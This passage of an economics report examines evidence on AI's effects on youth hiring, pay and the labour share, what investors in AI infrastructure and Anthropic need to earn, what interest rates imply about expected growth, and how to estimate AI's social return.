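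Controlling for education halves the gap, though it is unclear whether the smaller figure is the better estimate. School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case it is. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, controlling for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. With all three factors controlled for, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

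The studies above do not test the effect of lower immigration directly, although Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* lists immigration policy and tariffs among the possible causes of a weak job market. Lower immigration fits the pattern poorly. The shortfall in exposed jobs had already reached 15% by July 2025, only months after the United States tightened its policy. Fewer immigrants would also mean fewer workers in construction, cleaning and farming, which have low exposure, so the gap would narrow. A drop in foreign graduates taking computing jobs would widen it, so immigration may explain some of the recent change among programmers. Immigration also makes the surveys harder to interpret, because in 2024 the Census Bureau revised its migration estimates and therefore the weights that turn survey answers into national totals.

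AI has probably caused part of the fall in youth hiring, since none of the rival explanations would predict losses mainly in jobs where people hand tasks over to Claude. How much of the fall it caused is much less certain. Unemployment rates and benefit claims will not settle this, because both also respond to economic disruptions, natural disasters and the seasons (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026).

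### Pay

Imas and colleagues' model predicted that AI would hold down pay before it reduced employment. So far, payroll data show the reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs at any age. In exposed jobs, pay grew somewhat more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer and modestly faster for newly hired older workers. Both differences are small compared with the gap in employment. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in the jobs that AI affects most.

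In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI might be restraining American wages, including Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage*. They were reporting on the July paper by Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok took average pay in 321 occupations from a government survey of employers for 2015 to 2025 and adjusted it for inflation. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven met this threshold, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry clerks. The analysis controlled for differences in usual pay between occupations and for pay changes common to all occupations in each year. From 2023 on, real pay in exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, relative to the others, than in earlier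 years. Employment did not change significantly.

The 6.7% estimate falls sharply if the definition of a highly exposed occupation changes slightly. With a minimum score of 0.4, the effect is 1.9%. With a minimum of 0.6, it is 1.7% and not statistically different from zero, even though the effect should be clearest in the jobs that people use AI for most. The main result is more than three times as large as either of these, although Edlich and Slok describe it as lying between them.

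They may not have calculated the headline figure the way they describe. They also report an estimate for blue-collar occupations, which they could not have obtained by comparing the eleven highly exposed occupations with the rest, because none of the eleven is blue-collar. They could have obtained it from the raw scores. If the headline figure also comes from raw scores, 6.7% is the difference between a job with a score of 0 and a job with a score of 1, and no occupation scores above 0.75. The eleven average about 0.63 and a typical occupation 0.17, so the effect on the eleven would be nearer 3%. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose by 2% to 3% in four of the five most exposed occupations, compared with 0.4% in the average occupation, and fell by about 6% for programmers, the fifth.

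Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers and raise their pay. Programmers' relative pay would then fall partly because other workers' pay had risen. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected the pay of any industry or group, though he thought the evidence on entry-level jobs was growing.

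By contrast, the job site Indeed found that advertised pay in jobs exposed to AI had gained a premium of 5.7% since ChatGPT's release, after allowing for changes in the mix of occupations, Business Today reports. The premium fell to 4.7% when Indeed compared each job title with its own past pay, and to 2.4% when it allowed for seniority. Employers seem to be looking for more experienced people, and the premium for beginners is much smaller.

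Pay within an occupation can also hold up while people who would once have joined it earn less elsewhere. The graduates in the Census Bureau's study earned 13% less partly because they went into other industries, and a study that tracks pay by occupation would mostly miss them.

### Record-low labour shares

In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times (2026), *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*.

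The two figures differ mainly in what they cover. The bureau's share leaves out government and non-profit organisations, and counts part of the income of the self-employed as pay. The share of gross domestic income covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. For example, if a country's income is 100, 75 might come from business, 16 from government and non-profits, and 9 from housing, because statisticians treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves. At 52.8%, labour gets 39.6 of the business income. Perhaps 4 of that goes to the self-employed, leaving 35.6 for employees of businesses. If government and non-profits pay their staff 14, employees receive 49.6 in all, so the same economy can produce both figures. The two tend to fall together because most of each is the pay of business employees.

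The labour share falls whenever real pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, according to the bureau's Employment Cost Index, while output per hour grew by about 2%. Together these imply that the labour share fell by roughly 1.3 points. Inflation and the end of the pandemic's rapid pay rises are more likely causes of the fall in real pay than the shift in jobs from technology and professional firms to restaurants and health care, which some economists blame for weak average pay. That shift cannot explain the 0.4% fall, because the index holds the mix of jobs fixed.

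AI's direct effect on the labour share looks small. Edlich and Slok estimate that exposed workers have lost $28 billion a year in income. Even if their 6.7% figure is right, that is less than 0.1% of American output. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI does about 1.4% of people's work. If firms had stopped paying anyone for that work and output had stayed the same, the business labour share would be about 0.7 percentage points lower, which is a generous upper limit on AI's direct effect.

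AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Chip makers and cloud companies earn large profits from the investment boom and employ few people relative to their sales. Extra profits equal to 1% of business output would cut a labour share of 52.8% to about 52.3%, even if every worker's pay stayed the same. So far, this may have lowered the share more than AI replacing workers has. The share was falling long before 2022, and Autor and Kausik's work shows that wages can rise while it falls, so a record low is weak evidence that AI has made workers poorer.

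### Applying the evidence to AI that can do all work

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse only after machines can do most tasks. Steady pay and employment in 2026 are therefore consistent both with theories in which wages later collapse and with theories in which they never do.

American and French employers have mostly cut staff by not replacing people who leave, rather than by dismissing people, and the harm has fallen on beginners. But a firm can shrink this way only as fast as people leave. If 15% of staff leave each year, a complete hiring freeze cuts the workforce by 39% in three years. Human-level AI that costs the same as a human worker could make much faster cuts profitable, and experienced workers would then lose their jobs too.

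Experience would also protect workers less against human-level AI, which would have the knowledge that people pick up on the job. Today's AI lacks that knowledge, which seems to be why experience helps now. Less exposed jobs appear to have been a refuge for many young Americans since 2022, but most of those jobs would stop being one.

Human-level AI would also undermine the method most of these studies use, which is to measure AI's effect as the difference between more and less exposed jobs. If AI could do every job and pay fell by 30% in all of them, the estimated effect would be zero. Economists would have to rely on economy-wide measures such as the average wage and the labour share, which inflation, interest rates and migration also affect.

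## What investors in AI can expect to earn

Chip makers have profited from the AI boom, but the companies that buy the chips still have to earn their money back. The private return is what an investment earns its investors each year, as a percentage of what they put in. If an AI tool saves a hospital $1 million and the hospital pays $100,000 for it, the other $900,000 is a social return that does not reach the investors.

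### The yearly bill for a trillion dollars of equipment

Suppose investors spend $1 trillion on chips and servers that last five years and are then worthless, and they want 10% a year. A dollar that arrives a year from now is worth 1/1.1 dollars today to someone who could earn 10% elsewhere. So if the equipment brings in the same amount R each year, in billions of dollars, R has to satisfy

1,000 = R/1.1 + R/1.1² + R/1.1³ + R/1.1⁴ + R/1.1⁵

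which gives about $264 billion a year. About $200 billion of that only replaces what wears out. The $264 billion also has to be left over after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those take 40 cents of every dollar that customers pay, revenue has to reach $440 billion a year.

| Life of the equipment | Needed each year for 10% | Needed each year for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $475 billion |
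| 5 years | $264 billion | $334 billion |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $261 billion |

The bill depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the target return. Doubling the target return on equipment that lasts five years raises the bill by about a quarter, while cutting the equipment's life from eight years to three more than doubles it.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their full-year spending at $720 billion to $740 billion, based on the companies' own guidance. If all of that money went to equipment that lasts five years, the 2026 purchases alone would have to bring in about $193 billion a year after running costs. If spending stayed at that level for five years, the required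 income would rise to about $960 billion a year.

Both figures are somewhat too high, because buildings outlast chips and some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle already spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom.

The best evidence that the equipment earns a return comes from cloud computing, the business of renting out computers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its quarterly operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, an increase equivalent to about $30 billion a year (Asianet Newsable 2026, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*). Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91 billion. If the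 equipment bought with that money had produced the whole increase, it would be earning about a third of its price each year, after wear but before tax. The true return is lower, because some of the profit came from equipment bought in 2026 and from ordinary cloud services. Still, the results suggest that customers want the capacity.

Alphabet is spending about twice as much in 2026, and much of that equipment has hardly started to earn money. In the third quarter its spending exceeded the cash its business generated by $9.1 billion. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 (Amazon, 2025) to an outflow of $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Negative cash flow is normal for a company that is building quickly and does not show that the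 investment will fail, but it makes the companies more reliant on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds.

Some of the cloud companies' success also depends on money they invested themselves. Amazon and Google supplied about $41 billion of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before its stock market listing, and Anthropic spends heavily on their computers. The investor Michael Burry compares this to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs With Anthropic's Compute Liabilities*. Amazon's after-tax profit for the second quarter of 2026 was $62.6 billion, but it included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from the rising value of its Anthropic investments. That gain reflects what investors expect AI to earn, so it is not evidence that AI is already earning it.

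Several analysts have independently estimated how much revenue the whole AI build-out requires. According to *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, in the newsletter econjared, firms will need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year from AI by 2030, five to six times what they make now. The article argues that the industry is in a bubble, with trillions of dollars of profit expected eventually but not soon enough to justify the spending. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from the same spending plans and use similar rules for depreciation and required returns.

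### Anthropic and the $602 billion estimate

Anthropic is a cleaner test than Alphabet because all of its revenue comes from AI. It also had to publish its accounts before it listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $16.8 billion in the third.

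Anthropic's profit has been less steady. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports an operating profit of just under $1 billion in the second quarter, after a loss of $1.7 billion in the first. The operating loss was $693 million for the first six months and about $1.26 billion for the first nine, so Anthropic lost nearly $570 million in the third quarter. A likely reason is the cost of computing, which fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026 but then, Burry's figures imply, rose to about 59%.

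Anthropic has promised far more than it earns. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. The largest include:

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | $161.2 billion |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion |

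Anthropic can cancel some of these commitments, including the SpaceX deal, which it can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. But about $516 billion was broadly non-cancellable when the total stood at $795 billion, according to econjared in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*.

The Financial Times used these commitments to estimate how much revenue Anthropic needs. Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* gives the steps:

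| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Commitments in the filing, plus $150–175 billion of uncertain size, rounded | $1 trillion |
| A 20% return on that sum, after tax | $200 billion a year |
| The same profit before tax at 17% | $241 billion a year |
| Revenue that yields this profit at a 40% operating margin | $602 billion a year |

The 20% target comes from the returns of Alphabet (19%), Apple (43%), Meta (19%) and Microsoft (20%). These average about 25%, which would raise the required revenue to about $750 billion. Without Apple, the average is about 19%.

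The bigger problem is that the commitments are mostly future bills, not money that investors have put in. A shop that signs a ten-year lease at $100,000 a year will pay the rent out of its sales; it has not invested $1 million. An operating margin of 40% is what remains after Anthropic has paid for computing, so the estimate counts computing costs twice, once as a running cost and again as capital. The Financial Times itself called the exercise a rough approximation and said that treating the full $1 trillion as invested capital was an assumption.

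Investors had put in $141 billion before the listing, which together with a private sale of shares raised nearly $120 billion more. A 20% return on about $260 billion would require $52 billion of profit after tax. At the same margin and tax rate, that profit would require $157 billion of revenue, about a quarter of the Financial Times figure.

People who bought shares at the listing need much more, because they paid a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, far more than it had raised. To earn them 10% a year once its profits stop growing, Anthropic would need $150 billion of profit and about $450 billion of revenue. Other methods give similar revenue figures. Econjared's calculation, which works out the profits implied by the share price, gives $519 billion by 2031 for a $2 trillion valuation, or about $390 billion at $1.5 trillion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an earlier valuation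 of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. So $602 billion is not an absurd figure for people who bought at the listing, but the method behind it is wrong.

Whatever return it earns, Anthropic also has to pay about $452 billion for computing before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. If it spends half its revenue on computing, revenue has to average about $213 billion a year over that period, more than three times the third-quarter rate. Its roughly $250 billion of cash and short-term investments could cover a shortfall for a while. But many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, while about 80% of its sales in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, 2026).

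Investors seem to see both the promise and the risk. A week after the listing, the shares closed at $82.79, just below the $83 buyers had paid. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and some of its lower-ranking debt yields about 8.5%.

### Chip rents, prices and the wage bill

The $264 billion figure is based on the equipment earning the same amount every year, but chips usually earn less as newer ones appear. If the trillion dollars of equipment earns $264 billion in its first year and 30% less in each year after that, it brings in only about $730 billion over five years, and the investors do not get their money back. For them to earn 10% a year, the equipment would have to bring in about $447 billion in the first year.

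Rents for AI chips have held up so far. An Nvidia H100 costs more to rent in 2026 than it did three years earlier, which is strong evidence of a shortage, but shortages end. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for chips. This is a very good deal for SpaceX as long as Anthropic needs them, but Anthropic can end the agreement once it finds cheaper ones.

Competition can reduce AI companies' profits because their customers can switch to cheaper models. Suppose a company charges $1 for a piece of work and spends 48 cents on computing. If rivals force the price down to 60 cents, the company keeps 12 cents instead of 52 and has to sell more than four times as much to earn the same amount. Cheaper computing can offset the lower price, but rivals get cheaper computing too.

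Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) describes why investors worry about their returns. Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the best American ones, the price of a given level of ability has collapsed since 2023, and customers can switch models with almost no effort. Companies have started to switch. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's big customers, have been pushing their staff to use in-house models. The chief executive of the software company SAP said in Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) that SAP doesn't always need the best model.

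Morningstar expects the leading AI companies to keep an advantage. Their users generate data that improves the product, they get discounts for buying computing in bulk, and they employ many of the best researchers. Anthropic's revenue growth is evidence that customers will pay more for a better model, at least while programming is the main use. It is unclear whether they will still do so once a cheap model can do most of what they want. A lead of several months is worth a lot only if the best model can do profitable work that the others can't.

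Total demand depends on how much of the wage bill AI replaces. American employees receive about 49.6% of an economy of about $31.5 trillion, or roughly $15.6 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 give AI's share of that work and the saving on it, and whatever the buyers do not save is the most they could be paying for AI:

| Scenario for 2030 | Pay for the work AI does | Saving | Most that buyers pay for AI |
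|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.6 trillion | 26% | $0.5 trillion |
| Substantial | $1.9 trillion | 36% | $1.2 trillion |
| Extreme | $4.7 trillion | 55% | $2.1 trillion |

If the rest of the world together bought as much as the United States, sales in the substantial scenario would just reach the $2.4 trillion that analysts say the industry needs. AI companies could earn more than this by selling advertising and new products that replace nobody's work. Still, the comparison suggests that investors in the current build-out need more than steady progress. They need an outcome between Anthropic's middle scenario and its extreme one.

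### What the spending implies about productivity

Economists can also use companies' spending to work out what those companies must believe for the spending to make sense. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter assume that the AI industry earns just enough to cover its costs, including a normal return for investors. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the company's productivity. So if companies want 2.7 times as much equipment, they must think the business has become 2.7 times as productive.

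Wachter and Wachter estimate that investment from 2024 to 2027 will raise the stock of AI equipment 2.7-fold. They start with the $155 billion that the five largest spenders invested in 2022. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced what wore out, which implies a stock of $620 billion. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. About $1,400 billion of that replaces equipment that wears out over the four years, and the remaining $1,050 billion raises the stock to about $1,670 billion.

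An AI sector that much more productive would add about 5% to American output by 2030, since the sector started at only about 3% of the economy. That is still several times the gain in Acemoglu's forecast. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would raise the gain to about 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. The data support only the 5% gain. The 50% probabilities express the researchers' uncertainty and are not estimates.

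Even the 5% is based on what managers believe, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter suggest that managers could be collectively too optimistic, as in a bubble, or could be caught in a race. Suppose the winner of a market will earn $1 trillion, and each of five companies thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion to win $1 trillion. A race fits the current boom well, since the five companies are building for much the same customers. But managers might instead be too cautious and invest too little.

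The 2.7 figure is also sensitive to the data. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, which accounts for $1,090 billion of the total. The method gives a factor of 2.0 for Amazon alone and 6.1 for Oracle alone. Jessica Wachter said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026) that the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor as productivity. She thinks they will, though perhaps not by 2030, because individual companies have often tripled their productivity. It is much rarer for several of the world's largest companies to do so at once.

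### What interest rates imply about growth

Bond prices offer a test that does not depend on the judgement of technology companies. In a widely discussed essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. In the standard theory, the real interest rate is roughly

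impatience + θ × growth + yearly chance of catastrophe

where θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With impatience of 1%, a θ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 2% for ten years and then 20% for the next twenty, the average growth rate would be 14% and the 30-year real rate would be about 15%. A 5% yearly chance of catastrophe would add about five percentage points on its own.

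Real rates were far below that level. Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or they are badly underestimating it. Their academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory for both safe and dangerous AI. After three years of rapid AI progress, real rates were still low by the standard of their argument. In May 2026 the 30-year real yield on American government bonds was 2.7%.

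One objection is that expecting growth does not always make people want to spend early. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on what growth lets them buy. People have little reason to save if they just expect to own more of the same goods in 2040, but a very good reason if they expect to be able to buy an extra 30 years of healthy life. Workers who expect AI to lower their wages also have a reason to save, and more saving would push interest rates down.

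Another objection is that people may be unsure whether a boom will come. Wachter and Wachter calculated interest rates for an economy in which AI already dominates output and a further boom has a 4% chance of arriving each year. If people worry little about risk, the safe interest rate is about two percentage points higher than it would be without AI. If they are moderately cautious, it is only half a point higher, because they buy bonds to protect themselves in case the boom does not come, but the return that shareholders demand above the safe rate rises by about three points. An investor who wants a 13% return instead of 10% needs a trillion dollars of equipment to bring in $284 billion a year.

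*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when AI takes over work, each household's share of the proceeds depends on its wealth at that moment. In the model, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If households thought this way and expected such AI soon, low interest rates would be even harder to explain.

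These objections weaken the bond test, but low rates are still good evidence that bond buyers do not confidently expect explosive growth, or a catastrophe, within a few decades. They are poor evidence on whether buyers see a one-in-ten chance of either, or expect growth to be only a percentage point or two faster. Low rates are also consistent with the companies' spending, because the boom it implies would add less than one percentage point a year to growth through 2030.

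### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Investors have lost money before on technology that worked. In the mid-1840s, the British public bought shares in hundreds of planned railways, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line. The companies built about two-thirds of it, roughly tripling the network to more than 6,000 miles by 1850. By then railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. The new lines gave passengers and manufacturers a national railway and were often profitable to run, but competing routes shared the same traffic and many had cost too much to build.

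The telecommunications companies of the late 1990s laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of more than $12 billion, and an investor from Singapore later bought a majority stake for $250 million. Jessica Wachter said in the Capitol Forum interview that capital was probably misallocated, at least in hindsight, but those cables are all "humming right now". She also warned against overcorrecting, since companies can invest too little as well as too much.

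Bankruptcy transfers an asset without destroying it. If the $1 trillion of equipment earns only $100 billion a year after running costs, its first owners lose most of their money. Someone who then buys it for $379 billion earns a 10% return and can charge customers less than the first owners had planned.

The AI boom is already larger than the telecommunications boom relative to the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI spending will reach 2.4% of American output in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications, although they count AI companies' spending worldwide. A crash would also leave less behind than earlier booms did. Railway lines and cables lasted for decades, so the public had time to find uses for them. Most of the chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete or worn out by the early 2030s. Data centre buildings, power connections and the knowledge of how to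 train models would last longer.

### Returns if AI reaches human level

AI that matched human workers in both ability and cost would create a market far larger than the current build-out needs to earn a return. If AI did all the work of American employees for half of what they earn now, and running costs took 40% of the revenue, $4.7 trillion a year would remain. That would provide a 10% annual return on almost $18 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, about seven times what the five largest spenders plan to invest between 2024 and 2027.

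Investors would collect that money only if prices held up, and prices depend on how scarce compute is. In the bottleneck example where AI does tasks that account for half of all spending, a tenfold increase in machines and in the tasks they do lowers prices so much that the owners' total income falls by two-thirds. The people doing the remaining work gain. Nearly human-level AI could therefore be worse for investors than for anyone else.

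If machines can do every task, adding more compute does not have to reduce the return on each unit. In Restrepo's care home example, each unit of compute provides 0.2 units of care an hour whether the home has 200 units or 20,000, so the owners' total income rises in proportion to the compute they own. Because the rent per unit stays the same while chips get cheaper to make, each new investment earns a higher return than the last. That result depends on nothing else being scarce. If energy or land ran short, their owners would take much of the gain, and if returns diminished as Hanson assumes, rents would fall along with the price of computers.

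The companies that develop the models could still earn little. If only one company had human-level AI, it could charge almost as much as a human worker costs. If five had it, or if one released it with open weights, competition would push the price of an hour's work down towards the cost of the compute, and the owners of chips, power stations and land would get the income. Anthropic's filing treats using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and warns that rivals will overtake it if it does not manage this. At most one company can have a large lead, but that lead would be extremely valuable, which helps explain why companies spend so much to get one.

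Faster growth would also raise interest rates, and therefore the return that AI investments need to earn. If human-level AI pushed real interest rates up to 15%, a trillion dollars of five-year equipment would have to earn about $298 billion a year to match the return on a government bond. Investors who had bought long-term bonds or shares in companies with slowly growing profits would lose heavily, as would those who had lent to AI companies at the low rates of 2026.

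## What AI investment returns to society as a whole

The social return on AI, which AI Impacts hoped to help people estimate, has six main parts:

social return = investors' profit + users' gains + knowledge that others reuse − profit taken from rivals − displaced workers' losses − expected harm

Users' gains are what a product is worth to its buyers above the price they pay. Expected harm covers accidents and misuse, each weighted by its probability. Human-level AI would probably make most of these parts larger:

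| Part | Effect of human-level AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profit | Up or down | The market would be far larger, but competition could hold prices near the cost of compute |
| Users' gains | Up | Most kinds of work would become cheaper |
| Knowledge that others reuse | Up | AI could do research, though companies might keep more of the results secret |
| Profit taken from rivals | Up | A company with a clear lead could take over markets across the economy |
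| Displaced workers' losses | Up | Fewer jobs would remain that AI could not also do |
| Expected harm | Probably up | Anyone could get expert help in doing damage, though AI could also improve defences |

The price of AI mostly determines how investors and users split the gains. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping is worth $60 to a shopkeeper, who pays a person $40 for it and so gains $20. If AI does the work for $10 of compute and competition keeps the price at $10, the shopkeeper gains $50. If one company controls the AI and charges $39, the shopkeeper gains $21 and the company earns $29, so the total is still $50. But the higher price reduces the total gain across society, because people don't buy work that is worth only $15 or $30 to them.

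An AI investment can be profitable for a company but wasteful for society if the profit comes from rivals. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a slightly better AI model and wins customers who used to bring a rival $2 billion in profit, gaining $1 billion after costs. If the better model is worth an extra $0.3 billion to those customers, society has spent $1 billion to get $0.3 billion, unless others learn something useful from the work.

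### An hour of work that AI takes over

Suppose a firm pays a worker $40 an hour, and AI can do the same work for $10 of compute. Switching to AI saves the firm $30 an hour. If the worker then finds a job that produces and pays $25 an hour, they lose $15, so society gains $15 overall. If they find no job, they lose $40 and society loses $10, because output is the same but $10 of compute has been used. The value of the worker's free time reduces this loss, and society gains if that time is worth more than $10 an hour.

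The firm compares the cost of compute with the wage. For society, the right comparison is with what the worker does next, so some automation that pays for the firm does not pay for society:

| Cost of compute | Firm saves | Society gains if the worker then produces $25 | Society gains if the worker finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $39 | $24 | −$1 |
| $10 | $30 | $15 | −$10 |
| $25 | $15 | $0 | −$25 |
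| $35 | $5 | −$10 | −$35 |

The last row shows a so-so technology that the firm adopts anyway. If every displaced worker could quickly find another job at $40 an hour, the firm's saving and society's gain would be the same. They differ because of unemployment and because skills lose their value.

*GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the workforce for good. Real cases, like that of the older telephone operators, fall between these extremes. If a worker is unemployed for a year of 2,000 hours and then takes the $25 job, society loses $20,000 in the first year. It then gains $30,000 a year, which makes up the loss in eight months.

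Free time can be worth a lot. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones said that France produces only about two-thirds as much per person as the United States. He finds that the French are roughly as well off as Americans once he counts their extra leisure, longer lives and lower inequality, each of which adds about 10 percentage points. However, French workers mostly chose their holidays or voted for them, and an hour of unwanted unemployment is probably worth much less.

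These sums treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If the firm's owner is four times as rich as the worker, and a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the owner, the owner's $30 gain counts for $7.50 against the worker's $15 loss. The owner could pay the worker $20 and leave both better off, but nothing in the market makes that happen.

If human-level AI did every job for $10 an hour, no employer would pay a person more than $10 for the same work, so replacing one more hour of human work would gain society nothing. The gains would come from work that used to cost more than it was worth. For example, a parent who values an extra hour of tutoring at $25 won't buy it at $40 but will at $10, and society gains $15 without displacing anyone. As compute multiplied, there could be an enormous number of such hours.

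### What people gain from chatbots

Users' gains from chatbots are already large enough to measure. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average among users was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. These amounts are already net of any subscription price, because someone who gives up a subscription also stops paying for it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*).

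The number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million between the two surveys. *What is Generative AI Worth?* multiplies the number of users by the average value per user, and estimates that Americans' total gain rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The $172 billion is about 0.5% of American output. Official figures leave out most of this gain because they record what people pay rather than the value they get from a free chatbot.

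A minority of enthusiastic users accounts for most of the total. The median user wanted only $3.40 in 2025 and $11.40 in 2026. If everyone valued chatbots as the median user did, the 2026 gain would be $16 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, but a few very high answers can raise it a lot. In slides on the same line of research, Collis reports that 44% of users would give up AI tools for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. That 12% supplies about half of the $98 average, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they would really turn down the money.

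Some of what users value also comes at other people's expense. A chatbot that improves one job applicant's cover letter is worth a lot to that applicant, but if all the applicants use one, the employer still hires only one of them.

AI companies seem to have captured very little of this value so far. Collis compares the roughly $97 billion that American users gained in 2024 with the companies' combined American revenue of roughly $7 billion, and concludes that consumers received about 93% of the benefit. The companies' true share was smaller than the remaining 7%, because they had to pay for computing out of that revenue.

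### What past innovation returned

Innovators normally keep only a small share of the value their technology creates. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that in American business outside farming, they kept about 2.2% of the total between 1948 and 2001. He reasoned that productivity gains would raise profits if firms kept them and lower prices if firms passed them on. He judged that innovators started with around 7% of the gain, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

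The 2.2% is an average over all productivity growth, including growth from public research and everyday improvements that no company could have charged for. A company may keep a far larger share of the value of a successful product. The figure also counts only profit above a normal return on capital, so it does not imply that AI companies will fail to recover the cost of their chips.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the whole return on research spending. (This Jones is Benjamin, who also studied bottlenecks in research.) They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on exactly as it would have done. It saves a year's research budget, but every later advance arrives a year late, so people are poorer in every future year by one year's growth. The benefit of a dollar of research is therefore

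(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth of output per person, r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar is worth than a dollar today, and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. American growth has averaged 1.8% and research has taken about 2.7% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, being 1.8% richer for ever is worth 1.8/5, or 36% of a year's output. Dividing by 2.7% gives $13.30 of benefit for each dollar.

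Because the calculation uses the whole economy's growth and the whole research budget, it includes failed projects and duplicated work. Profit that one firm takes from another cancels out. The calculation does assume that research causes all growth in output per person and that the benefits arrive at once. Jones and Summers tested a series of changes:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
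|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Discount rate of 10% | $6.7 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Net private investment also counts as a cost | $5.3 |
| All growth in capital per person also counts as a cost | $4.0 |
| True growth is 0.65 points higher than recorded | $18.1 |

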